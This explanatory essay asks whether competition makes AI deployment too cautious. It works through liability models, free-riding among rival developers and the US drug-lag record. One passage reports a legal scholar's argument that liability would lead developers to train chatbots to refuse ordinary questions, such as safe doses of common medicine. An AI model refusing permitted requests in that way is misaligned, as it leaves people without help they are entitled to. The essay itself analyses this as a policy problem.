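# Does competition make AI deployment too cautious once forgone benefits are counted?

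## What it means for AI deployment to be too cautious

AI deployment is too cautious when developers hold back a system whose expected benefits to everyone exceed its expected harms. Deployment here means making a system available for real use, not developing it or testing it in private. The argument that deployment is too cautious rests on forgone benefits, the gains people would have had from a system while its deployment was delayed. Such delay need not result from competition, because firms have other reasons to wait. Critics more often accuse AI companies of releasing systems too early for fear of losing the market to a rival, and the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a recent economic model along those lines.

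In June 2026, Aidoc was working on software that would read chest X-rays and draft preliminary reports on more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Suppose a developer has such a system ready and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for another year. If the software is as good as it looks, the delay means that radiologists will miss tumours it would have caught. If it has a hidden flaw, releasing it now would put the flaw in every hospital that buys it.

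The developer does not know which of these is true, and the record of earlier products is little help. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviews every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early December 2025. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of the 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated the three in the title on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Someone who favours more testing can cite these numbers, as can someone who doubts that regulators are holding such devices back.

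### The two errors

A developer can err by releasing something harmful or by withholding something useful. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, a study of FDA drug approval, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. They use a formula to show how much a drug's value depends on the weight given to each. Without the drug, a patient survives with probability s. Treating the disease raises that probability by i, and side effects lower it by r. If a death the drug causes counts w times as heavily as a death it prevents, the value of taking it is s + i − wr.

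If w, the weight given to deaths a drug causes relative to lives it saves, is 1.5, a drug that saves 15 percent of patients and kills 10 percent is just barely acceptable. A drug that saves 12 percent and kills 10 percent would be rejected, even though two more patients in every hundred would live. Viscusi and Zeckhauser set w at 1, which means choosing whatever keeps the most people alive. They argue that the FDA in practice puts far more weight on errors of commission, partly to avoid blame.

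People are blamed more readily for causing harm than for withholding help. Investigators can often identify the people an approved drug killed and trace the cause, but if a useful drug stays off the market, nobody can tell which of the patients who died of their disease it would have saved. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the agency, also points out that the mistake of approving a harmful drug tends to correct itself because the injuries come to light. There is no such evidence of what a drug would have done if nobody takes it.

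The X-ray software fits the same pattern. If it misses a patient's cancer, the patient has the scan and report as evidence and may hire a lawyer. But if a tired radiologist misses a cancer during the year of testing, the patient won't know that the unreleased software might have caught it.

The victims of delay are sometimes identifiable. The family of Abigail Burroughs, who had cancer of the head and neck, tried and failed to get her the drug Erbitux before it was approved, and the court case that followed made her a known example of harm from delay. Harm from a released system can also be hard to see. If the software made radiologists slightly worse at spotting one disease, the extra deaths would show up only in statistics, if anyone collected them. Nor are victims of delay necessarily numerous because they are hard to identify. Their number depends on how good the withheld system is, which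 the developer is unsure about.

### Three causes of delay

Complaints about slow deployment often fail to distinguish between the behaviour of rivals, liability and regulation. A firm may delay because it expects a competitor to release first and wants to learn from the result. It may also delay because it would have to compensate people injured by its system. Or a regulator may forbid release until the system has passed a review. This kind of regulation takes effect before anyone can use the product, while liability takes effect after harm has occurred.

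The threat of lawsuits, approval procedures and the behaviour of rivals can all delay deployment, but only the last is an effect of competition. A developer with no competitors would still face lawsuits and approval procedures, but would have no rival launch to watch. So a slow regulator, or a medical feature that a company dropped on its lawyers' advice, is not evidence that competition makes deployment too cautious, however much patients lose. The remedies also differ, because faster approval does not help a firm that is waiting to see how its rival's launch goes.

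### A developer without rivals

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) first models a single firm, to study caution without competition, and then adds a second. The firm has a system that is unsafe with probability λ. If the system is safe, the firm earns a profit of 1, the unit for all other amounts, and users receive a consumer surplus of C. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it, so someone who pays $20 for a second reading of an X-ray but would have paid $50 has a surplus of $30. If the system is unsafe, it causes a total harm of D, and the firm pays L of that as liability. Liability only moves money from the firm to other people, so society's loss is D whatever the size of L.

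Take first a single period with no opportunity for tests. The firm's expected payoff is (1 − λ) − λL, which is positive when

λ < 1/(1 + L).

For society the expected payoff is (1 − λ)(1 + C) − λD, which is positive when

λ < (1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

The two thresholds coincide when L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose that consumer surplus is 4 and the harm from an unsafe system is 100. Society then gains from deployment if the probability that the system is unsafe is below 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. A liability of 100/5 = 20 gives the firm the same threshold.

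| Liability L | Share of the harm that the firm pays | Firm deploys if λ is below | Compared with society's 4.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% | too bold |
| 20 | 20% | 4.8% | the same |
| 30 | 30% | 3.2% | too cautious |
| 100 | 100% | 1.0% | far too cautious |

A firm that bears only part of the harm it causes can still be too cautious if it captures an even smaller share of the benefit. When L = 30, the firm bears 30 percent of the harm from an unsafe system but collects only 20 percent of the benefit from a safe one. Suppose the probability that the system is unsafe is 4 percent. Society expects to gain 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 0.8 from deployment, but the firm expects 0.96 − 0.04 × 30 = −0.24, so it keeps the system off the market. The firm's choice is certain to match society's only when the two shares are equal.

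Assuming a consumer surplus of four times profit seems reasonable. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI chatbots give American users a surplus of about $172 billion a year, compared with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion. This comparison uses revenue rather than profit and covers only chatbots.

The size of the harm matters just as much. If liability stays at 30 but D rises from 100 to 1,000, society's threshold falls to 0.5 percent while the firm's stays at 3.2 percent, so the same firm under the same law is now much too bold. The Institute for Law & AI starts from a similar premise, that developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk. Consumer surplus can still be large under this premise, since customers' gains are not part of the developer's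 profit either. Whether a firm is too bold or too cautious depends on whether a larger share of the harm or of the benefit falls on others.

Lawyers raise this problem as an objection to strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. He argues that if the developer had to pay in every such case, it would have strong reason not to offer diagnosis at all, however many other patients the chatbot helped. He prefers negligence, under which the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

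One reply is that a business that cannot cover the damage it does should close. In the model, this is right only when C is zero, because otherwise the firm's revenue understates what the business is worth. Another reply is to keep strict liability and subsidise developers for the benefits they do not capture. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate the subsidy for a technology with so many uses. He adds that even a generously subsidised developer would still train its model to refuse questions whenever an answer might lead to a claim, such as questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The second objection is stronger, because a general subsidy does not change what the firm stands to lose on any particular answer.

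### Releasing now or after a year of tests

The developer of the X-ray software could also test it before deciding whether to release or abandon it. Choi and colleagues model this option with two periods. Pre-release testing in the first period catches a share β of unsafe systems and never flags a safe one, so passing makes a system more likely to be safe but doesn't prove that it is. If 10 percent of such systems are unsafe and tests catch 80 percent of those, a system that passes still has a 2.2 percent chance of being unsafe. Deploying in the first period instead reveals for certain whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes harm once and the firm then withdraws it.

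Let δ be the weight on the second period relative to the first. Provided that β is above δ/(1 + δ), the firm deploys at once if

λ < 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L),

tests first and deploys after a clean result if λ is above that level but below

1/(1 + (1 − β)L),

and otherwise never deploys. When the two periods count equally, the proviso means that tests must catch more than half of unsafe systems; if they catch fewer, waiting for them never pays.

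With C = 4, D = 100, equal periods and tests that catch 80 percent, society does best to release immediately when the risk is below 5.9 percent, and to test first and release after a clean result when it is between 5.9 and 20 percent. A firm with a liability of 20 has the same thresholds, because the rule L = D/(1 + C) holds here too. A firm with a liability of 30 has thresholds of 4 and 14.3 percent, which makes it too cautious in two ways. At a risk of 5 percent, it spends the year testing when society would gain more from immediate release, so users lose a year of benefit. At 17 percent, it abandons a system that would have been worth releasing after a clean test, so users lose the benefit altogether.

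All of this assumes that withdrawal stops the harm. If it does not, early deployment loses the advantage of letting the firm learn and then pull out, which weakens the case for going first.

### Two benchmarks

When more than one firm is in the market, "too cautious" has to be defined against a benchmark, and Choi and colleagues use two. The joint-profit benchmark is the timing the firms would choose together to maximise their combined profit. The social benchmark is the timing that maximises total benefit minus total harm, regardless of who receives or bears them. They call entry insufficient when fewer firms deploy early than would under the chosen benchmark.

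Liability and the technology are the same whether firms compete or decide jointly, so any difference between what the same firms do in the two cases is the effect of competition. The difference between their joint choice and the social benchmark reflects how far the firms' own costs and benefits differ from everyone's.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. In the earlier single-period case without tests, with a liability of 30 and a risk of 4 percent, two firms deciding together would both stay out. If rivalry drove them in, they would lose money and the public would gain. With a liability of 10 and a risk of 7 percent, two firms deciding together would deploy, at an expected loss to society. If each instead held back hoping the other would go first, they would be too cautious by the standard of their own profits, but the public would be better off. Choi and colleagues therefore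 recommend first setting liability so that the firms' joint interest agrees with society's, and then dealing with the distortion that competition adds. In their two-firm model, that distortion can be a rush to deploy or a reluctance to go first.

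## The argument that rivals wait for each other to go first

Suppose two companies have each built software that reads chest X-rays. Whichever sells to hospitals first will find out whether its software misses tumours that a radiologist would have caught. If it does, that company will have to compensate the patients. The other company can learn much of this from the news without risking anything, then release its own product with more confidence or drop it. Both companies can see this in advance, so each has a reason to let the other go first.

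A firm free-rides on its rivals' trials when it delays its own deployment to learn from theirs. Managers need not be timid or irrational to do this. A launch produces safety information that is valuable to every firm with a similar product, but only the firm that launches bears the risk. Because nobody pays that firm for what its rivals learn, it launches later or less often than would maximise the firms' combined profit. Users also lose the benefits they would have had in the meantime. More competition may not help, because each new competitor can also wait to learn from other firms' launches. Well-designed liability rules do not solve the problem either, because they make a firm pay for harm to others but do not reward it for informing them.

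### Earlier models of waiting

Economists worked out most of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies firms that may each have a risky investment opportunity. Their prospects are better when more firms have an opportunity, but a firm learns that another has one only when the other invests. The firms do not compete for customers, so they affect each other only through the information their investments reveal.

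Chamley and Gale proved that the result is inefficient. Ohio State University lecture notes with the same title as their paper, *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, explain why. If investing now is profitable on average but waiting to see what others do would be even more profitable, the firms cannot all invest at once, because each would prefer to wait. They cannot all wait either, because then nobody would learn anything. In the only symmetric equilibrium (an outcome in which all firms follow the same strategy and none gains by changing its own), each firm invests with the probability that makes investing and waiting equally attractive. But a firm that invests immediately has learned nothing from the others, so firms earn no more on average than if they could not observe each other, and delay uses up the whole gain from learning. When there are many patient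 firms, they almost never make a bad investment, but they sometimes all abandon a good one.

Firms can learn from the results of a rival's AI launch as well as from its decision to launch. Bolton and Harris (1999) analysed learning from results in *Strategic Experimentation*. Their players choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one whose average return they can discover only by trying it. Everyone sees everyone else's results, so each player is tempted to free-ride by letting others try the risky option. But a player may also try it today because a good result will encourage others to try it tomorrow, and the first player will then learn from their results. Bolton and Harris found that free-riding still dominates in equilibrium.

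In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) simplified the problem by assuming that a single success proves the risky option good. One of their examples is a group of health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug. They proved that free-riding makes the outcome inefficient whenever players base their choices only on their current shared belief about the risky option. In the symmetric equilibrium, the players together experiment as much before giving up as a single player would alone.

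To see how large the shortfall can be, suppose that a good new drug is worth twice as much as the old one and that the discount rate equals the rate at which a good drug produces successes. Under their formula, N authorities acting jointly should keep trying the drug until the probability that it is good falls to 1/(N + 2). One authority alone would stop at 1/3, as would ten acting separately, but ten acting jointly would continue until 1/12. Starting from even odds that the drug is good, the ten would do about three and a half times as much testing jointly as separately before giving up. They stop sooner when acting separately because an authority that runs one more trial bears the full burden of it but gets only a tenth of the benefit.

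News about a technology's safety often comes as failures rather than successes. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, give the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of incidents raised suspicions that lithium-ion batteries had caused fires on Boeing's 787. When news arrives this way in their model, having rivals makes a firm more willing to try the new technology than it would be alone. As long as nothing fails, each firm becomes more confident and keeps using it, which gives the others more evidence.

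Suppose a good battery never fails, a bad one costs twice as much on average as the old type, and the discount rate equals the bad battery's failure rate. A lone firm would try the battery if the probability that it was bad was below 67 percent. Two rivals would do at least some experimenting up to about 72 percent, and two firms acting jointly would go up to 75 percent. So the rivals are bolder than a lone firm but more cautious than they would be if they decided together. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) similarly finds that sharing knowledge can encourage innovators to explore and substantially reduce free-riding. These results are consistent with the claim that rivals are too cautious only if the comparison is with a joint decision.

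Disclosure rules also affect the incentive to wait. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, conclude that someone who controls the release of evidence could speed up adoption of a new technology by publishing bad news immediately and delaying good news. If firms expect to see a rival's clean safety record soon and for free, they have more reason to wait for it.

### A model of two AI developers

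In these models, a firm gains no extra customers by being first. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) adds that advantage to a model of two firms considering the same risky project. The first to invest gets a larger market share, while the second gets information about whether the project is profitable. Depending on which matters more, the firms either race to invest or try to outwait each other. The two-firm model of Choi and colleagues has the same conflict but adds pre-release testing and harm to the public.

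Two identical firms each face the single developer's choice between deploying in the first period and testing privately. If each system is unsafe with probability λ, the probability that both are is

λ² + ρλ(1 − λ),

where ρ measures how closely the two risks are correlated. If each system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance that both are is 1 percent when the risks are independent (ρ = 0) and 10 percent when they are identical (ρ = 1). Choi and colleagues expect correlation between AI systems because developers adapt many of them from a small number of foundation models, large general-purpose models whose flaws the adapted systems may inherit.

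As before, a firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system or loses L from an unsafe one. If both firms deploy, they split the market, so each earns ½ or loses L/2. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the deployed systems were safe, and any unsafe ones leave the market. A firm that tested instead of deploying sees its own test result, which it keeps private, and decides whether to enter. If its rival already has a safe system on the market, the rival keeps a share k > ½ and the latecomer gets 1 − k.

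How much a latecomer learns from a rival's launch depends on ρ and on its own tests. In the earlier example, a clean test lowers a 10 percent risk to 2.2 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two firms' systems, the risk after a clean test falls further, to 1 percent, if the rival's launch went well, but rises to almost 20 percent if the rival's system failed. A firm with a liability of 20 deploys only if the risk is below 4.8 percent, so it would stay out after the rival's failure, and watching the rival would have saved it from a bad launch. A firm with a liability of 1 would deploy after a clean test whatever had happened to its rival, so it has nothing to gain by waiting for the rival's results.

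### A case in which neither firm goes first

The calculation is simplest when the risks are perfectly correlated, so that one launch settles whether both systems are safe. If the two periods also count equally (δ = 1), the expected payoffs are:

- both deploy early: ½[2(1 − λ) − λL] each
- one deploys early: (1 − λ)(1 + k) − λL for the leader and (1 − λ)(1 − k) for the follower
- neither deploys early: ½[(1 − λ) − λL(1 − β²)] each

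If both systems are unsafe, there is a 1 − β² chance that at least one firm's test misses the flaw and that firm deploys in the second period.

Now let λ = 0.62, L = 1, β = 0.72 and k = 0.55. Each system is more likely to be unsafe than safe, the tests are mediocre, and being first brings only a small lasting advantage. The table gives one firm's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| The firm's choice | If its rival deploys now | If its rival tests first |
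| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 0.070 | −0.031 |
| Test first | 0.171 | 0.041 |

A firm that deploys early alone has a 38 percent chance of earning 1 now and 0.55 later, and a 62 percent chance of losing 1, so it expects to lose 0.031. Its rival waits, enters only if the launch goes well, and expects to earn 0.38 × 0.45 = 0.171 without risk. Each firm does better by testing before deploying, whatever the other does, so neither deploys early and each expects to earn 0.041. If both deployed early, each would expect to earn 0.07, raising their joint profit from 0.081 to 0.14. Entry is therefore insufficient by the joint-profit benchmark.

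The firms would jointly do just as well if only one of them went first, because with identical risks a second launch adds no information. Both would be better off than if they both waited if the follower paid the leader between about 0.072 and 0.130, but the model doesn't include such a payment.

The result also depends on the firms keeping their test results private. When both systems have the same flaw and only one firm's test detects it, the other firm still deploys and causes the harm. If they pooled their results, a flaw would go undetected only if both tests missed it, which happens with probability 0.28², or about 8 percent. Waiting would then give them a joint profit of 0.331, more than twice the 0.14 from early deployment. A single firm with one system would also wait, because it would expect 0.206 from testing first and 0.14 from deploying now.

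So the firms in this example are too cautious only if they can agree on when to deploy but cannot share their test results. Anyone who could get them to cooperate would do better to have them share results than deploy earlier. This weakens the example as an argument for faster deployment, though if the tests were less reliable, early deployment could still be better for the firms jointly even after they shared results.

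### How the same model produces a race

The first-mover advantage in that example was small. If the first firm keeps 90 percent of the later market, a firm that deploys alone expects 0.102, while a latecomer expects 0.038. Both then deploy immediately. This also maximises their joint profit, so competition causes no distortion.

Suppose the tests also improve to catch 95 percent of unsafe systems. Waiting then becomes the better joint choice, because each firm gets 0.160 if both wait and 0.070 if both deploy. But a firm that expects its rival to deploy gets 0.070 by deploying too and only 0.038 by waiting. So either both firms wait, or both deploy because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute the second outcome to fear of missing out.

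If the risk then falls from 62 to 55 percent, with everything else unchanged, the payoffs become:

| The firm's choice | If its rival deploys now | If its rival tests first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 0.175 | 0.305 |
| Test first | 0.045 | 0.198 |

Each firm does better by deploying now, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both tested first. The result is a race to the bottom, with a joint profit of 0.350 instead of the 0.396 they would earn by waiting. This happens because the firms cannot commit, which is also why both stayed out in the earlier case.

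Choi and colleagues find that, with L = δ = 1, the type of distortion depends on λ. When λ is just above 50 percent, there can be a race to the bottom. Once λ passes 2k/(1 + 2k), which is 52 percent for k = 0.55 and 64 percent for k = 0.9, there can be insufficient entry instead. Above about 73 percent there is no distortion, because the systems are so risky that no firm deploys early, whether the firms compete or decide jointly.

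Each range shows which distortion can occur for some combination of test quality and correlation, so a firm in the middle range will not necessarily wait too long. The ranges also depend on the assumption that when two outcomes are possible, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. Without this assumption, races driven by fear of missing out can occur in the middle range too.

A larger first-mover advantage (k) gives each firm more reason to deploy early. It does not change the best joint choice, because it only determines how the firms divide the later market. Raising k can therefore correct insufficient entry, but it can also create a race if the tests are good enough.

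Correlation can make either distortion worse. When systems are similar, a firm learns more from its rival's launch, which increases the reward for waiting. Similar systems are also more likely both to be safe, in which case the firms will compete directly in the second period and having been first is worth more. Higher correlation makes races more likely in the range where they occur and, with some exceptions, makes insufficient entry more likely in the range where that occurs. Knowing that AI developers build on similar models is therefore not enough to determine whether they are deploying too early or too late.

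Better tests do not have a consistent effect either. If tests are poor, deploying early can be the best way to find out whether a system is safe, both for each firm and for the firms jointly. If tests are very good, firms can usually rely on their own results and have little need to watch a rival. Insufficient entry typically occurs when test quality is between these extremes. With identical risks and L = δ = 1, the distortion switches from insufficient entry to a race when β exceeds √(1/(2k)). For this switch to happen, tests must catch more than 95 percent of unsafe systems when k is 0.55, but only about 75 percent when k is 0.9.

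In these calculations, competition splits the market without lowering prices. When Choi and colleagues let competition reduce total profit as well, races occur under a wider range of conditions. The effect on insufficient entry is mixed, as it occurs over a narrower range of test quality but at lower levels of correlation.

### How risky a system must be before firms wait

Waiting for a rival is attractive only if deploying first has a negative immediate expected payoff, which happens when λ is above the single-period threshold of 1/(1 + L). Below that threshold, a firm that deploys early expects to make money immediately and also gets the first mover's share later, so it deploys whatever its rival does.

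In the examples so far L was 1, so a failure cost the firm no more than a safe system would have earned it in one period. With so little at stake, a firm would wait only if it thought its system more likely to fail than to work. A company is unlikely to consider releasing X-ray software that it expects to be unsafe. Free-riding can matter at more realistic levels of risk only if failure costs the firm much more. The next table keeps k = 0.55, β = 0.72 and identical risks, and changes only the liability.

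| Liability L | Immediate expected payoff is negative if λ is above | Only one firm deploys early | Neither deploys early, though joint profit would be higher if they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 52.4% to 58.0% | 58.0% to 65.9% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 5.2% to 6.5% | 6.5% to 8.8% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 1.1% to 1.4% | 1.4% to 1.9% |

When only one firm deploys, joint profit is the highest possible without pooled tests, since the risks are identical. The last column shows the harmful delay. With a liability of 99, this delay occurs only if the risk is between about 1.4 and 1.9 percent. At 1 percent both firms deploy early, and at 2 percent they would choose to wait even if they decided together.

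When liability is high, the top of this range is only about 1.4 times the bottom. A developer that estimates its system's risk at between 1 and 3 percent cannot tell whether the risk falls in the range, and neither can a critic who accuses it of free-riding. The width of the range depends on k and β. It would also grow if the first-mover advantage were close to zero, and the range would disappear if that advantage were large.

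This kind of delay is also hard to separate neatly from delay caused by liability. A firm facing a 1.6 percent risk waits for its rival if L is 99, but would deploy immediately if L were 20. Competition explains why the two firms do worse than they would if they acted together, but they wait only because a failure would cause them such a large loss. In the equations, losing customers' trust would have the same effect as a court judgment if it hurt the firm as much. But a developer that expects to bear only a small part of the harm it causes has little reason to let its rival go first, unless it thinks its system is quite likely to fail.

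The range remains even if liability is set at L = D/(1 + C), the level that aligns a single firm's choice with society's. In the earlier example, this rule gave L = 20, and two firms would still both wait at risks between 6.5 and 8.8 percent even though their joint profit favoured early deployment. The rule does make the range matter much less for products whose possible harm is small relative to their benefits, because L is then low and the firms wait only when a system is very likely to be unsafe.

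### Waiting for a rival to fail

A firm may also hold back hoping that its rival will fail and leave the market. Choi and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the risks are independent, so the firm learns nothing about its own system from a rival's launch.

In the next example, λ = 0.62, k = 0.55 and L = δ = 1 as before, but ρ is 0 and tests catch 78 percent of unsafe systems. If both firms deploy early, each expects 0.188. If both wait, each expects 0.181. If only one deploys early, it expects 0.052 and the firm that waits expects 0.193. Waiting is again the better choice whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if both deployed early. A firm that waits while its rival deploys learns nothing about its own product, but there is a 62 percent chance that the rival will have to withdraw. If that happens and its own system is safe, the firm that waited has the whole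 market in the second period.

The loss here is small, with joint profit at 0.361 instead of a possible 0.376. It also occurs only if the tests catch between about 77 and 79 percent of unsafe systems. Below that range, a firm that expected its rival to deploy would deploy too, and above it, waiting would be best for the firms jointly. The motive to wait is weaker still when risk is low, because a firm gains little by waiting to see whether its rival fails when the rival is very likely to succeed.

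Publishing safety information would not discourage this kind of waiting, because the waiting firm wants its rival's customers. This kind of waiting also requires a different sort of market, one in which rival products fail for different reasons. Two X-ray products built on the same foundation model might well fail for the same reason. The firm that waited would then have no safe product to offer when its rival withdrew.

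## The argument from slow drug approval

Opponents of AI regulation often point to American drug approval, where they say caution has caused many thousands of deaths. Drug approval involves a regulator rather than rival firms, but researchers have spent more than fifty years trying to measure how much both delay and haste harm patients, and there is no comparable record for AI yet.

### What changed in 1962

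Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object within 60 days. It had to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. Under these rules an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries gave pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because most of the safety evidence was anecdotal.

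Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, more than 10,000 worldwide according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports 17 in the United States. The American cases occurred because the company had already given the drug to 1,200 doctors without the agency's knowledge.

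In October 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove through well-controlled clinical studies that a drug was effective, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The agency had 180 days to decide. Companies also had to obtain the informed consent of trial participants and report serious side effects after launch.

In *Regulation and Drug Development* (American Enterprise Institute, 1975), Wardell and Lasagna argue that these requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide, which the FDA had kept off the market under the old law. This slightly understates the value of the consent rule, since about 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in what amounted to an unregulated trial. But the most demanding new requirement was proof of effectiveness, and thalidomide was an effective sedative.

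### Measuring the drug lag

By the mid-1970s, critics were blaming the amendments for a drug lag, the delay between when a useful drug could be available and when patients can get it. The economist Sam Peltzman had already tried to estimate the cost of the new rules in 1973. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. As the Becker Friedman Institute explains, Peltzman compared what consumers gained from having fewer ineffective drugs on sale with what they lost because effective ones never arrived. He concluded that the law had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) gives his estimate of the net cost as $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

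McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, responded to Peltzman's study with a comment in the journal that had published it. Peltzman judged whether drugs worked partly from their sales, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing useless ones. But a doctor whose patient recovers cannot easily tell whether the drug was responsible, which is why controlled studies are needed. The law also may not have caused the fall in new drugs after 1962. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors warier, or chemists may have run out of easy discoveries.

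A comparison with Britain avoids some of these problems, because British companies had access to the same science and had seen the same disaster. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached each market from 1962 to 1971. Of the 82 that reached both, 43 came to Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 came to the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. At the end of 1971, another 77 drugs were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

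These counts do not show whether American patients were worse off. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, conceded in Time's *Medicine* that there was a lag, but denied that the country had missed any significant breakthrough. Wardell and Lasagna disagreed, citing among other drugs propranolol, a beta blocker for heart conditions. It reached the United States three years after Britain, and the FDA took another five years to approve it for angina. In 1975 the agency had still not approved it for high blood pressure.

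For five years, Britain had a safer type of sleeping pill, a benzodiazepine, while the FDA had approved no benzodiazepine for that purpose. Wardell and Lasagna calculated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in that time, and that a safer drug could have prevented a third of the sleeping-pill deaths. They based that fraction on New Zealand, where the safer drug had a third of the market. The estimate assumes that the people who died would have been as likely to switch as anyone else, and it leaves out the dependence that benzodiazepines can cause.

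Britain seems to have suffered little harm from its earlier access. Wardell and Lasagna found only three drugs sold in Britain but not in the United States that had to be withdrawn or restricted because of toxicity, and none did much damage overall. Most drug deaths involved old drugs. In a study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, medical treatment caused 27 deaths, of which only two involved new or recent drugs.

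Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, concluded that Britain had gained on balance from combining a more permissive policy with more rigorous monitoring after launch. In Britain, about 80 part-time physicians followed up selected reports of side effects. The FDA received only a quarter as many reports as Canada did in 1971. The British record therefore supports early release only with close monitoring afterwards. Even Britain's system was slow to detect a wave of asthma deaths in the 1960s, which Wardell and Lasagna link to overuse of inhalers. They add that tests before launch could not have reliably detected that kind of harm.

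The lag continued after the early studies. *The drug lag*, which covers 1977 to 1987, found that the United States was still behind Britain by an average of 1.9 years, and that the gap did not narrow between the first and second halves of the period.

### Faster review and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions, with targets of six to ten months for most applications. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate the effect. They found that faster access was worth between $14 billion and $31 billion, including $7 billion to $11 billion for producers. They equated the total with 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

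Philipson and colleagues calculated the gain by converting dollars into years of life at $100,000 a year, not by counting people who lived longer, so the total includes company profits as if they were health. Their estimate of the loss looks too high at first sight, because they attributed every withdrawal to the new law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

But the estimate of the loss relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies chose to report to the FDA, and most cases go unreported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, the estimate based on these reports was 1,349 deaths. A later estimate, based on the records of Kaiser Permanente patients in California, implies between 39,000 and 62,000 deaths. If each death meant the loss of 16.2 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, the loss from Vioxx alone was between 627,000 and 998,000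 years. That is at least twice their highest figure for the benefits of faster review.

An FDA official dismissed the larger death toll as the product of a mathematical model with many assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx. But faster review would need to be responsible for only 14 to 49 percent of the harm, depending on which estimates are right, to cancel out the gain.

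Even if the original estimate were correct, it would not be an argument for abolishing approval, because companies still had to run their trials under the new law. The law only gave the FDA more money and a deadline for reading the results, so the estimate supports hiring more reviewers more clearly than it supports letting companies skip tests.

### How strict the threshold should be

Any regulator that relies on trials will sometimes approve a useless drug because of a chance result. By convention, trials keep the probability of this error to 2.5 percent, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates which probability would minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, it is between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual level. For prostate cancer, it is between 1.2 and 1.5 percent.

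An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the method in detail. It assumes that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two possibilities are equally likely before the trial. Approving an ineffective drug causes a loss of c₁ per patient, and rejecting an effective one causes a loss of c₂, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₁ at 0.07, using national data on harm from medical treatment, and calculated c₂ from the deaths and disability that each disease causes.

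Suppose the trial produces a score that averages 0 for useless drugs and d for effective ones, measured in standard errors. The regulator should approve the drug if its score is above

d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d.

When the two errors are equally harmful, the second term is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. The deadlier the disease, the larger c₂ and the lower the threshold. A larger trial increases d, which makes both errors rarer, but it also delays an effective drug for everyone. The method therefore sets the size of the trial as well as the threshold.

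| Disease | Cost of rejecting an effective drug (c₂) | Best probability of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

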